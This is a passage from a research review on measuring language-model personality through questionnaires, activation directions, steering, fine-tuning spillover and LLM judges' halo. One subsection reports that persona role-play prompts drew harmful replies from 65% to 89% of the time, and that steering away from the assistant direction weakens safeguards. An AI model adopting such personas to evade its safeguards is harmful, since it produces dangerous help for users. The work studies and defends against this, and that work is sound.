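Plisiecki and colleagues describe a dimension of content, whereas Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models on Big Five scales to directional bias. The two groups may partly be describing the same thing. A model that denies having feelings disagrees with both "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed", and a model that readily claims feelings might agree with both, at least on different occasions. The response model of Meyer and colleagues counts either pattern as bias, because opposite items get the same answer. Some of this directional bias could therefore be a consistent position on whether such items apply to a language model at all. This explanation works less well for the choices between gambles in their study, which don't ask about inner states.

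The follow-up's new data are ambiguous in the same way. Across 183 open-weight models, A and B correlated at .36, but only at .03 after the researchers controlled for acquiescence. A and B therefore seem to be separate dimensions that share a response bias. However, the researchers measured acquiescence with only two pairs of opposite statements, the anxious and relaxed pair and one about being pleased with oneself, so their correction may also remove real differences in willingness to claim feelings. The web page for their questionnaire, *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, advises users to be cautious about models with extreme acquiescence.

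The comparison of base and post-trained models suggests a real increase in agreement. After post-training, scores rose by .09 to .20 on every group of items where agreement counts towards A. They fell by .22 on the reverse-keyed items, such as staying calm and following rules, so the models agreed more with those too. In the response model, this pattern corresponds to an increase in directional bias of about .16. Since only 4 of the 24 items on scale B are reverse-keyed, two thirds of that increase would enter the B score and would account for about half of its observed rise of .20. However, some of the change could come from the answer format, because base models could choose only from the numbers on the response scale, while most post-trained models answered through a chat format.

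The two original studies also tested different models. Meyer and colleagues tested mostly open-weight models, which were more biased than the proprietary ones, while the 45-questionnaire study included many more large commercial models. The mix of models affects the number of factors. In the follow-up, A and B correlated at only .13 among 69 post-trained models that used their own chat templates, but at .63 among 32 mostly very large models accessed through a hosted service. The choice of items also matters, since Contreras found five factors with a questionnaire written for language models.

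Two or more sources fit the evidence better than one. Directional bias can explain why high-scoring models agree with such varied items, but it does not easily explain why low-scoring models endorse distress when they answer for someone else. How much each source contributes to the 47.1% is unknown.

An analysis could settle this by estimating each model's bias from items unrelated to feelings, then testing how much of the component remains after correcting for that bias. The table shows how high-scoring models should answer, compared with low-scoring ones, under each of three explanations. The statements about conduct might be "I am tidy" and "I am messy".

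| What high scores reflect | Nonsense statements | Opposite statements about conduct | Opposite statements about feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional bias towards agreeing | More agreement | More agreement with both | More agreement with both |
| Claiming an inner life | No difference | No difference | More agreement with both |
| Distance from the assistant role | No difference | More agreement with the undesirable one only | More agreement with the unpleasant one only |

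Researchers could start with the data released by Plisiecki and colleagues. The 45 questionnaires include the Big Five Inventory–2, which has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Researchers could recode all answers in the direction of agreement and correlate the two kinds of item across the 50 models, as Meyer and colleagues did. A clearly negative correlation would mean that the two studies differ because of their models or procedures. If the correlation were positive, researchers could estimate each model's bias from the inventory's conscientiousness items, which mostly concern conduct, then remove that bias and recompute the component from the other 44 questionnaires. If the component shrank to little more than expected by chance, it would be a method factor. If most of it remained and still followed inner-life content, claiming an inner life would be a separate source of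 shared variance. Running the analysis separately for small open-weight models and large commercial ones would show whether the result depends on which models are tested.

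## Assistant-likeness in model activations and under training

It is unclear from questionnaire answers whether the dominant component across 45 questionnaires reflects the assistant role or a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale. Researchers can also look for the role in a model's activations, recorded while it writes ordinary replies. In three open-weight models, Lu and colleagues found that the characters a model plays differ most in how closely they resemble its default assistant. Whether this resemblance also links trait scores depends on how much the traits vary along the same direction, and the evidence on that is mixed.

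### Finding the assistant direction

The three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five system prompts per role. Different characters would likely answer the questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model in each reply fully took on the role, showed some of the role but still identified as an AI, or did not play the role. The researchers dropped the last group. For each role, they then averaged the activations of each remaining group that had at least ten replies. A role could therefore produce two points, such as a full robot and a partial one, and each model had 377 to 463 points in total.

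The first principal component of these points had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so the researchers compared how strongly each role loaded on the component. These loadings correlated above .92 between every pair of models. For the second component, the correlation was .89 between Qwen and Llama but below .61 between either of them and Gemma.

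The default assistant was not among the points. When the researchers added it afterwards, it lay only 3% of the way in from one end of the roles' range on the first component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine. The assistant direction described earlier, the average assistant reply minus the average role, also points roughly the same way as the first component. At the middle layer, their cosine similarity is above .71 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction).

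The researchers then repeated the analysis with 240 traits. For each trait, they prompted the models to show it and to avoid it, and subtracted one average activation from the other. The first component of these trait directions has "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. Its loadings correlate above .81 between models. In Gemma and Qwen it runs from calm to edgy, and in Llama more from agreeable to antagonistic.

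Desirability would also predict much of this pattern, but it does not easily explain why "whimsical" and "goofy" lie far towards the edgy end in Gemma.

### Changing behaviour along the direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Unsteered models usually said they were language models. When steered away from the assistant, they took on the assigned role more often. Qwen, for example, claimed to have been born in São Paulo when playing an economist. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

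The second test used 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of these prompts got harmful replies, compared with at most 4.5% of the harmful questions asked alone. Steering the models towards the assistant made harmful replies much less common. A gentler method, which corrects the activations only when they fall below a typical assistant level, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four benchmarks.

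The direction therefore affects a model's behavior as well as its self-descriptions, but it is a poor measure of good character. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing the demon gives more harmful replies. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful replies at .39 to .52, which leaves at least 73% of the variance in that rate unexplained.

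Models seem to learn part of the assistant role from their pretraining text. When the direction was added to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, both described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and as friendly or kind. Gemma also mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, while Llama mentioned fewer traits related to openness. Assistant-likeness may therefore raise or lower different traits in different models.

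### The direction in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarities with the English direction averaged .743 and ranged from .378 for Swahili to .911 for Spanish.

Sampling error explains little of this. Two separate English extractions agreed at .969, and two in Swahili at .886. Languages with more text on the web tend to be closer to English (a rank correlation of .774), but Chinese agrees with English at only .621 despite having a lot of web text.

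A model's assistant-likeness score can also vary by language. Measured along the English direction, the default assistant scored as less assistant-like in all 30 other languages than in English, and least so in languages with little web text. Some of this gap may arise because the English direction captures less of what distinguishes the assistant in other languages.

In a steering test in nine languages, steering away from the assistant along each language's own direction produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English direction. The assistant directions therefore overlap enough to work across languages, but not enough to count as one fixed scale. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent the assistant and other characters, uses a similar contrast as a measuring scale without treating it as the only assistant direction.

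### How many directions do traits need?

One direction can't describe all the differences between roles. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70% of the variance between roles. For traits, they needed 4, 4 and 7. These are few components for hundreds of roles and traits, but one would be enough if there were only a single general factor.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found two dominant axes among 385 trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B, social warmth and intellectual competence. They compared the similarities between directions with the correlations between human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on the same traits, and the two sets of values correlated at .77. Some of this agreement may come from the method, because the prompts named characters whom the human raters had placed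 at the extremes of each trait. On a subset of 220 traits, removing the names lowered the correlation from .78 to .64, which is still substantial.

The human ratings show which traits people believe go together. A model learns from text that people wrote, so its trait directions may overlap because of those beliefs, even if the traits do not go together in the model's own behavior. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control, found a cosine of .75 between the directions for "calm" and "dependable", and .64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless". It attributes such overlaps to cultural stereotypes and language patterns in the training text.

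Findings differ on whether the Big Five directions overlap. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, report directions close to right angles to each other. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, report cosines from −.55 (agreeableness and neuroticism) to .68 (extraversion and openness). Reversing neuroticism makes all ten cosines positive, with an average of .39, so the favourable ends of the five traits point partly the same way. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues also found that three components held over 90% of the variance among the five directions, though the largest three of five components always hold at least 60%.

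The studies extracted their directions in different ways.

| | Text behind the activations | Calculation | Overlap between traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Replies in the style of 406 fictional characters | Regression of each character's trait score on the activations | Almost none |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Texts labelled high or low on one trait | High average minus low average | Moderate to strong for most pairs |
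| Geng and colleagues | Replies as characters at either end of a trait | Average at one end minus average at the other | Two dominant axes |
| Lu and colleagues | Replies with instructions to show or avoid a trait | Average with the trait minus average without it | One leading component and several smaller ones |

Subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another keeps every average difference between the two sets. If the agreeable texts are also calmer and more polite, calmness and politeness become part of the agreeableness direction. Regression finds the direction that best predicts the trait score, and gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot for other reasons. This can largely remove a strong component common to all traits.

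Results can depend on how the directions are calculated, even with the same model and characters. Frising and Balcells also computed the direction of greatest variance for each trait, and these directions tended to align across traits. They conclude that it is still unclear whether personality in the model consists of independent factors or one shared structure with small deviations.

The near-right angles between the trait directions are also weaker evidence of separate traits than they appear, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Frising and Balcells also averaged all characters with the same trait score before fitting the regression, which left few data points and many directions that would fit them. The directions do carry information about the traits, since they correctly separated adjectives describing high and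 low levels of each.

### Separate directions can give correlated scores

Directions at right angles can still produce trait scores that move together. If *x* is the activation for one reply and *u* and *v* are two trait directions, the scores are *u·x* and *v·x*, and their covariance is

covariance = uᵀ Σ v,

where Σ describes how the activations vary across replies. The covariance depends on this variation as well as on the angle between *u* and *v*.

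For example, suppose the honesty and caution directions are at right angles and the assistant direction runs halfway between them. If the replies have a variance of 9 along the assistant direction and 1 perpendicular to it, each trait score has a variance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the scores correlate at .80 even though the cosine between the two trait directions is 0. To test for a general factor, researchers therefore need to correlate the scores across cases rather than rely on cosines.

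Behaviour does not closely follow the angles between directions either. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), directions for roles such as sceptic and judge had absolute cosines below .17 with a direction built for sycophancy, yet steering with them worked about as well as steering with the sycophancy direction. When Bhandari and colleagues forced their five trait directions to be at right angles to one another, the directions steered the models much less effectively.

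*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) steered 14 models on the Big Five and found that other traits changed along with the targeted one. These changes did not match the pattern psychologists expect from the two broad human factors, stability and plasticity. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for pairs of personality tendencies and found that the directions for the two individual tendencies explained only part of the direction for the pair. Adding separate trait directions can therefore miss part of what happens when traits change together.

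### Training a model on one trait

Hunter and colleagues measured such side effects in behaviour. They tried to raise each of 24 traits in four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight example answers in the prompt, further training on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning using a judge's score for the trait as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method suited every model.

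The researchers call a change in an untargeted trait spillover. They convert the judge's 0–100 score *s* to a proportion, q = (s + 0.5)/101, and then to log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 95 (0.70 in log-odds) counts as larger than a rise from 50 to 60 (0.40). They then divide each change by the trait's standard deviation to make changes comparable across traits.

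In the 237 runs that clearly moved their target, the average effect on other traits was about a quarter of the effect on the target (median ratio .27). The ratio ignores the direction of each change, so random error inflates it, and the researchers ran each combination only once. But much of the pattern is repeatable, since spillover from training on example answers correlated at .71 with spillover from the same training in the other models.

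A factor analysis of 19 of the traits found three clusters, which account for about half of the variance and recur in all three models:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

If assistant-likeness were the only source of spillover, the admired traits in the second and third clusters should form one group. Training on example answers for cooperation had effects that are even harder to explain with a single factor. On average across the models, it lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

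The analysis also favours separate clusters. The researchers used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated and tends to divide a general factor among them. They also subtracted each method's average spillover before the analysis, so a shift common to all runs of a method could not appear as a factor.

One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored all 24 traits, so some of the correlation between traits could come from the judge's general preferences. To limit overlap between traits, the researchers scored every example answer on every other trait and removed questions whose high and low answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait. They rewrote these questions, kept the versions with the least overlap, and added new questions where needed.

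This filtering reduces overlap that comes from the questions, but it can also remove real relations between traits, and it doesn't correct for any bias the judge has towards a certain style in the trained models' replies. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 replies and agreed closely with the first (rank correlation .92), though the two judges may share biases.

### Drift that does not depend on the trait

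Much of the spillover was similar whichever trait the researchers targeted. They define drift as the average change in a trait across all the runs aimed at other traits. In training on example answers, predictions based on drift alone correlated at .58 with the observed spillover in a new run.

In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Training on neutral data, which targeted no trait, moved the three scores in the same directions by 0.15, 0.15 and 0.34.

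The drift moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at .88 with the difference between the base model and the post-trained one. Some of this correlation could arise because scores near one end of the scale have more room to move inwards, but it was still .72 after the researchers controlled for the starting level. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any further training undoes part of post-training. If so, developers can make a model less assistant-like while trying to change something else.

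The model that wrote the training text may also matter. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on neutral replies from three other models. Its traits moved towards those of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini when it was trained on their replies, with correlations of .90 and .71. For Nemotron, the correlation was .38, no better than chance.

Activations also show a common shift. Hunter and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each of an earlier set of 24 traits and measured how its activations changed on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between these changes were positive, from .09 to .84, even for traits that should be opposites. A common axis made up about 52% of the length of each change, which alone would give any two changes a cosine of about .27 (.52 squared). Because these copies started from a base model, their common shift can't be a return to one,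 so drift doesn't always mean moving away from the assistant.

During a single training run, drift can make many trait metrics move together. Suppose a monitor scores trait *j* at several checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, and

score_j = starting level_j + b_j × drift + error,

where drift grows from 0 to 1 over the run and b_j is the effect of the full drift on that trait. Every trait with a b_j other than zero then rises or falls steadily, and traits that rise correlate positively with one another and negatively with those that fall.

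For Qwen3.5-9B, b_j is 0.72 for claims of sentience and −0.99 for care for the user. If the monitor takes eleven evenly spaced measurements with an error of 0.1 standard deviations, the two scores should correlate at about −.87. A researcher might conclude that claims of sentience make models less caring, although neither trait affects the other in this example. More checkpoints would not prevent this mistake, because they would all come from the same drift.

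Comparing the run with one on neutral data of the same length and by the same writer would show how much of the change is unrelated to the target. Researchers can also correlate the final changes across many runs with different targets. A drift of the same size in every run does not affect these correlations.

Training can also reduce the number of directions along which a model's personas differ. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 10 if the variance is split equally among ten components, and 1 if it is all in one. After training on insecure code, a Qwen3 model had a lower ratio across its personas, especially in the layers near the output, though this result comes from only one training run per condition. With a lower ratio, trait scores for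 those personas are less able to vary independently.

### What activations add as a measurement channel

Reading a trait score from activations doesn't require the model to choose a number or the word "agree", so a tendency to favour one end of a scale doesn't directly affect the score. It can still affect the score indirectly, through the way researchers build the trait direction. Frising and Balcells took their trait scores from agree/disagree questionnaire answers that Llama gave in character, so a tendency that varied between characters would affect the direction.

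Blas and colleagues found that answer format can strongly affect a model's activations. At every layer of 14 models, they trained simple classifiers to separate statements that express a trait from statements that express its opposite. The classifiers were perfect in only 0.6% of cases when they used activations recorded while a model produced the statements themselves, but in every case when they used activations from "yes" or "no" answers about whether a statement described the model. The researchers attribute this to the meaning of the words "yes" and "no", so a direction built from such answers may partly measure agreement.

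Judges are another possible shared source. Lu and colleagues used trait directions only from prompts where a judge rated the two sets of replies very differently, and Geng and colleagues kept only replies that a judge scored above 70 or below 30. If the judge mistakes a formal tone for conscientiousness, formality becomes part of the direction, and the resulting scores will agree with that judge's ratings partly because both reflect formality. The effect can be small, as Yoo and colleagues found the same trends across languages when they used all the replies without filtering by the judge.

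Activations averaged over a reply depend on its text, even when no judge is involved. Lu and colleagues fed the post-trained Gemma's replies to its base version, which had no assistant training, and got nearly the same first component (a cosine of .93) and almost identical role averages. An activation score and a judge rating of the same reply can therefore agree because both depend on its style. Recording activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would avoid this particular overlap.

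The conversation's topic also changes the score. In simulated conversations, the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position on the assistant direction. Coding questions kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Two channels that measure the same disposition may therefore disagree if one uses coding tasks and the other uses personal conversations.

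The biggest gap in the evidence is that Lu and colleagues compared roles within a model, not different models acting normally. Trait scores for fifty models acting normally could differ for reasons other than assistant-likeness, particularly if all fifty stay close to the assistant end. To test whether assistant-likeness explains those differences, researchers would have to extract an assistant direction in each model, measure the default assistant's position relative to that model's own range of roles, and check whether these positions predict trait scores from other channels. Three models are too few for this test. It also requires access to each model's activations, which rules out most of the large commercial models in the questionnaire studies.

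## Halo in ratings by language model judges

Researchers can't read the activations of most commercial models, but a language model judge can rate any reply a model writes. These ratings don't depend on how the rated model uses a response scale, but they have their own method factor. One judge often scores several traits, so a single impression of the reply can influence all the scores.

### Three reasons why ratings correlate

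When a judge rates several criteria in one call, it writes the scores one after another, so each score depends on the text before it, including the scores and reasons the judge has already given. For example, if the judge has just called a reply honest, that remark becomes part of the input for its caution score.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) calls this anchoring. When a judge scored several attributes of a text in one output, later attributes tended to get higher scores than they merited if an earlier one had scored high. Judges also agreed less with experts about a summary's coherence when they scored other attributes first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the criteria and found that a criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests.

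Ratings of honesty and caution can therefore correlate for three different reasons:

- Real covariation: models that write more honest replies also write more cautious ones.
- Halo within a call: an overall impression or an earlier score affects the other scores in the same call.
- A standing standard: the judge has the same preference in every call, such as a liking for polite and tidy replies, whichever criterion it is scoring.

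Halo within a single call and a standard that the judge keeps across calls both fit the broad definition of halo, but they need different remedies. The table shows which sources of correlation remain under three rating procedures.

| Honesty and caution scores come from | Real covariation | Halo within a call | One judge's own standard | A standard all judges share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
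| Separate calls to one judge | Remains | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Separate calls to different judges | Remains | Removed | Removed | Remains |

Suppose two trait scores correlate at .60 when one judge gives both in a single call, .45 when the same judge gives them in separate calls, and .35 when different judges give them. If the sources of correlation add up, halo within a call contributes .15 and the judge's own standard contributes .10. The remaining .35 could be real covariation, a standard that all the judges share, or both.

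How much each source of halo matters also depends on whether the analysis compares single replies or whole models. A model's trait score usually averages ratings of many replies. Averaging removes most of the effect of impressions that vary at random between replies, but none of the effect of an impression that comes from the model's usual style. Halo within a call can therefore be strong for single replies and still explain little of the difference between models.

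### Correlated criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied ratings on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. For each query, a judge compares a model's reply with one from a fixed baseline model. In a single call, the judge gives five-point verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. The judge is instructed not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlations between criteria, averaged over four judges, were above .93 for most pairs.

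The researchers also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the criteria. They fitted

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + residual,

and a second version that added squares and products of the five scores. The unexplained variance is the share of the differences in overall verdicts that the better of the two versions fails to predict.

| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
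|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These percentages of unexplained variance do not measure halo. If one impression determined every rating, and the overall verdict correlated at .93 with each criterion, the five criteria would leave at most 14% of the verdict's variance unexplained. Figures as high as 90% suggest that the overall verdict varies at random or depends on something outside those criteria. Failed calls also affect the percentages, because the software recorded a tie when it found no verdict in the judge's output. This happened for 13% to 17% of the scores DeepSeek-R1-32B gave without reasoning.

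The correlations above .93 are better evidence of halo, but a reply that is good in one way can also be good in others. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent answer will do badly on correctness, completeness and style. The definitions also overlap, because correctness, as defined in the judge's instructions, includes following the user's requests about style and formatting.

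Human ratings of the same texts can show how much correlation to expect between scores for different qualities. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that language models' scores for different aspects of a text correlated with each other significantly more than human scores did. *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, found that language model judges' scores for simplicity and for preserving the original meaning correlated above .8, compared with .25 for human raters.

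Random error in the human scores could account for some of that gap, but it would have to be severe to account for all of it. If the true correlation were .8, human ratings would correlate at .25 only if their reliability were about .31. In *DETECT*, the judges' scores also correlated with human scores much more strongly for meaning (.77) than for simplicity (.28). If a judge repeated its meaning score as its simplicity score, the repeated score would be expected to correlate with human simplicity scores at roughly .19 (.77 × .25), not far below the observed .28.

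On Arena-Hard Auto, Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Halo between criteria scored in the same call is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the same models came out on top on different criteria. Models that are better on one criterion may really be better on the others, or the judges may apply the same general standard whichever criterion they are asked to score.

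An earlier experiment suggests that judges apply a consistent standard based on style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a top-scoring model's replies on the same benchmark. Changing one important fact in each reply lowered the model's overall score by 13%. Rewriting the replies in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the factual claims, lowered it by 96%.

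The two changes differ in size, because a new tone affects every sentence while a false fact affects only one. The experiment also measured the overall score, which may legitimately depend on tone. A direct test of halo would check whether the sarcastic replies lost points for correctness even though their facts had not changed.

The same study shows that judges can distinguish between some criteria. Across four judges, the overall score correlated .999 with style, .963 with completeness and .881 with correctness, but only .114 with conciseness.

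### Residual halo in essay grading

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separated halo from real covariation more carefully. Twelve judges from four providers graded 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity (its tendency to give low scores) and the difficulty of the competency, and the residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

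Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge awards 160 for each, so both residuals are positive. If a judge's residuals for different competencies tend to rise and fall together across essays, something other than the essays' estimated quality is causing the pattern. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation among the residuals.

The first comparison was between the language model judges' halo values and those of trained people who had graded English essays on several traits. The judges averaged .26, while the people averaged close to zero on one set of essays and .26 on the other. The judges met the criterion set in advance for showing more halo than people, but by only .016. The comparison also mixed two languages and two marking schemes.

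Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges grade the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and used one model per set to calculate residuals for both the judges and the humans.

| | Judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese essays for judges, English for people | .15 to .49 (mean .26) | .00 to .07 on set 7; .26 on set 8 |
| English essays, set 7 | .07 to .36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
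| English essays, set 8 | .27 to .58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

The result reversed, with no judge showing more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained people. The question remains open because the second check was not planned in advance and the values depend heavily on how the model estimates essay quality.

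That dependence may understate the judges' halo. In the second check, 11 of the 13 raters behind each quality estimate were language models. An impression that all 11 shared would count as part of the essay's quality and disappear from their residuals. A human rater with a different overall opinion would then deviate in the same direction on every trait, which would look like halo. The human values fit this explanation. For the same people, they were .00 to .26 when the analysis included only human raters and .36 to .59 when it included the judges. The second check is good evidence about halo peculiar to one judge, but it can't rule out an impression they all share.

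When six of the cheaper judges graded 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each competency, their median halo fell from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six. About half of the residual correlation in these judges' scores therefore came from scoring the competencies together. The rest could come from a standard that each judge keeps across calls, or from real links between competencies that the statistical model doesn't capture.

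### From essays to traits

The mechanism should carry over to trait ratings, but the size of the effect may not. Sunkavalli's judges used a marking scheme with defined competencies and returned only short lists of scores, without reasons. Students wrote the essays, so a preference for the typical assistant style could hardly have affected the results. That preference could matter much more when language models write the rated texts, and desirable traits such as honesty and patience may be harder to tell apart than spelling and argument.

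Judges do not always merge traits when they rate personas. Zhang and colleagues used a judge for one of their three channels and checked three Campbell-Fiske criteria in 360 tests on one dataset. Scores for the same trait from different channels agreed significantly in 99% of the tests. They agreed more than scores for different traits from different channels in 79%, and more than scores for different traits from the same channel in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68%.

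Two-thirds of the tests involved the judge. Even if all the other tests passed, at least 52% of these must have passed too, which would be very unlikely if the judge gave every trait the same score. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst. However, the personas were written to differ, so their real differences were probably larger than those between assistants in their default state.

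Researchers can also create a general factor by accident if they change judges partway through rating the models. In essay grading, judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56. Severity creates no correlation between traits when one judge rates every model, because it shifts every model's score equally. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. If a change of judge lowered every trait score by 0.74 standard deviations for half of the models, two otherwise unrelated traits would correlate at about .12.

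### Interference between criteria rated together

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria in the same call. Judges rated medical conversations against checklists of up to ten criteria, first with one call per criterion and then with all the criteria in one call. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both conditions on 88.7% of the criteria, but its full set of verdicts stayed the same for only 36% of the conversations.

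Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same procedure agreed at least 98% of the time. Averaging repeated joint calls would therefore not remove the interference.

Interference grew with the number of criteria. On answers to research questions, scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate scores by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the scores.

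Interference between criteria need not produce halo. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave a reply 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality in separate calls. In the joint call, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. Halo would have kept the two scores close, but the judge seems to have contrasted the criteria. The study shows that joint ratings are not independent, but it measured how often verdicts changed, not how strongly the criteria correlated, so it doesn't show whether joint rating raises or lowers that correlation.

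Separate calls are not always more accurate than joint ones. On the medical conversations, rating the criteria separately slightly raised Qwen3-32B's agreement with GPT-4.1 (83.0% against 81.5% for joint ratings) but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3-8B (72.9% against 77.3%). Seeing related criteria together may give a weaker judge useful context. Researchers testing whether two traits are distinct still have good reason to use separate calls, because a joint call can create or hide a relation between the traits.

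### Consistent scores that miss the trait

A judge's standing standard distorts ratings most when the judge responds weakly to the trait itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this with small edits to scientific claims. Seven language model judges assessed whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others made the claim broader or more confident, for example by removing "may". Three people, who did not know which version was the original, decided whether an edit made the claim go beyond its evidence.

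The judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. They detected 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. They looked very reliable on the harmless edits, where they kept their verdict 94.5% of the time.

Removed hedges matter for ratings of honesty and caution, because a model that drops a justified "may" overstates how certain a claim is. In the two-channel model above, a judge that misses such changes has a low trait loading *a*. Even a moderate style preference could then account for most of the differences in its scores. The experiment tested only one criterion, so it does not show how strongly a judge's scores for different traits correlate.

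Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal halo. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on surface features, such as length, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between replies. Part of a judge's agreement with people can therefore come from relying on the same surface features.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Agreement between judges has the same limitation because, as in the two-channel model, a standard that two judges share raises their agreement just as the trait does. Their scores correlate at .70 if the trait accounts for 70% of the variance in each judge's scores and they share no standard, but also if the trait accounts for 20% and a shared standard for 50%. The correlation alone therefore can't distinguish these two cases.

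*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the Big Five ratings that Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini gave to model dialogues. It treats their agreement as evidence that the two judges are consistent with each other, not as proof that people would see the same traits.

Tasks with trusted answers show that judges do share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at .39 on average. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

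effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation of their errors. Nine judges gave 2.18 effective votes, and at this correlation no number of judges could give more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together. Differences in how hard the items were explained only a small part of the shortfall.

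Stronger judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on comparisons between replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Across six leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different providers (.42) as between Google's own models (.40).

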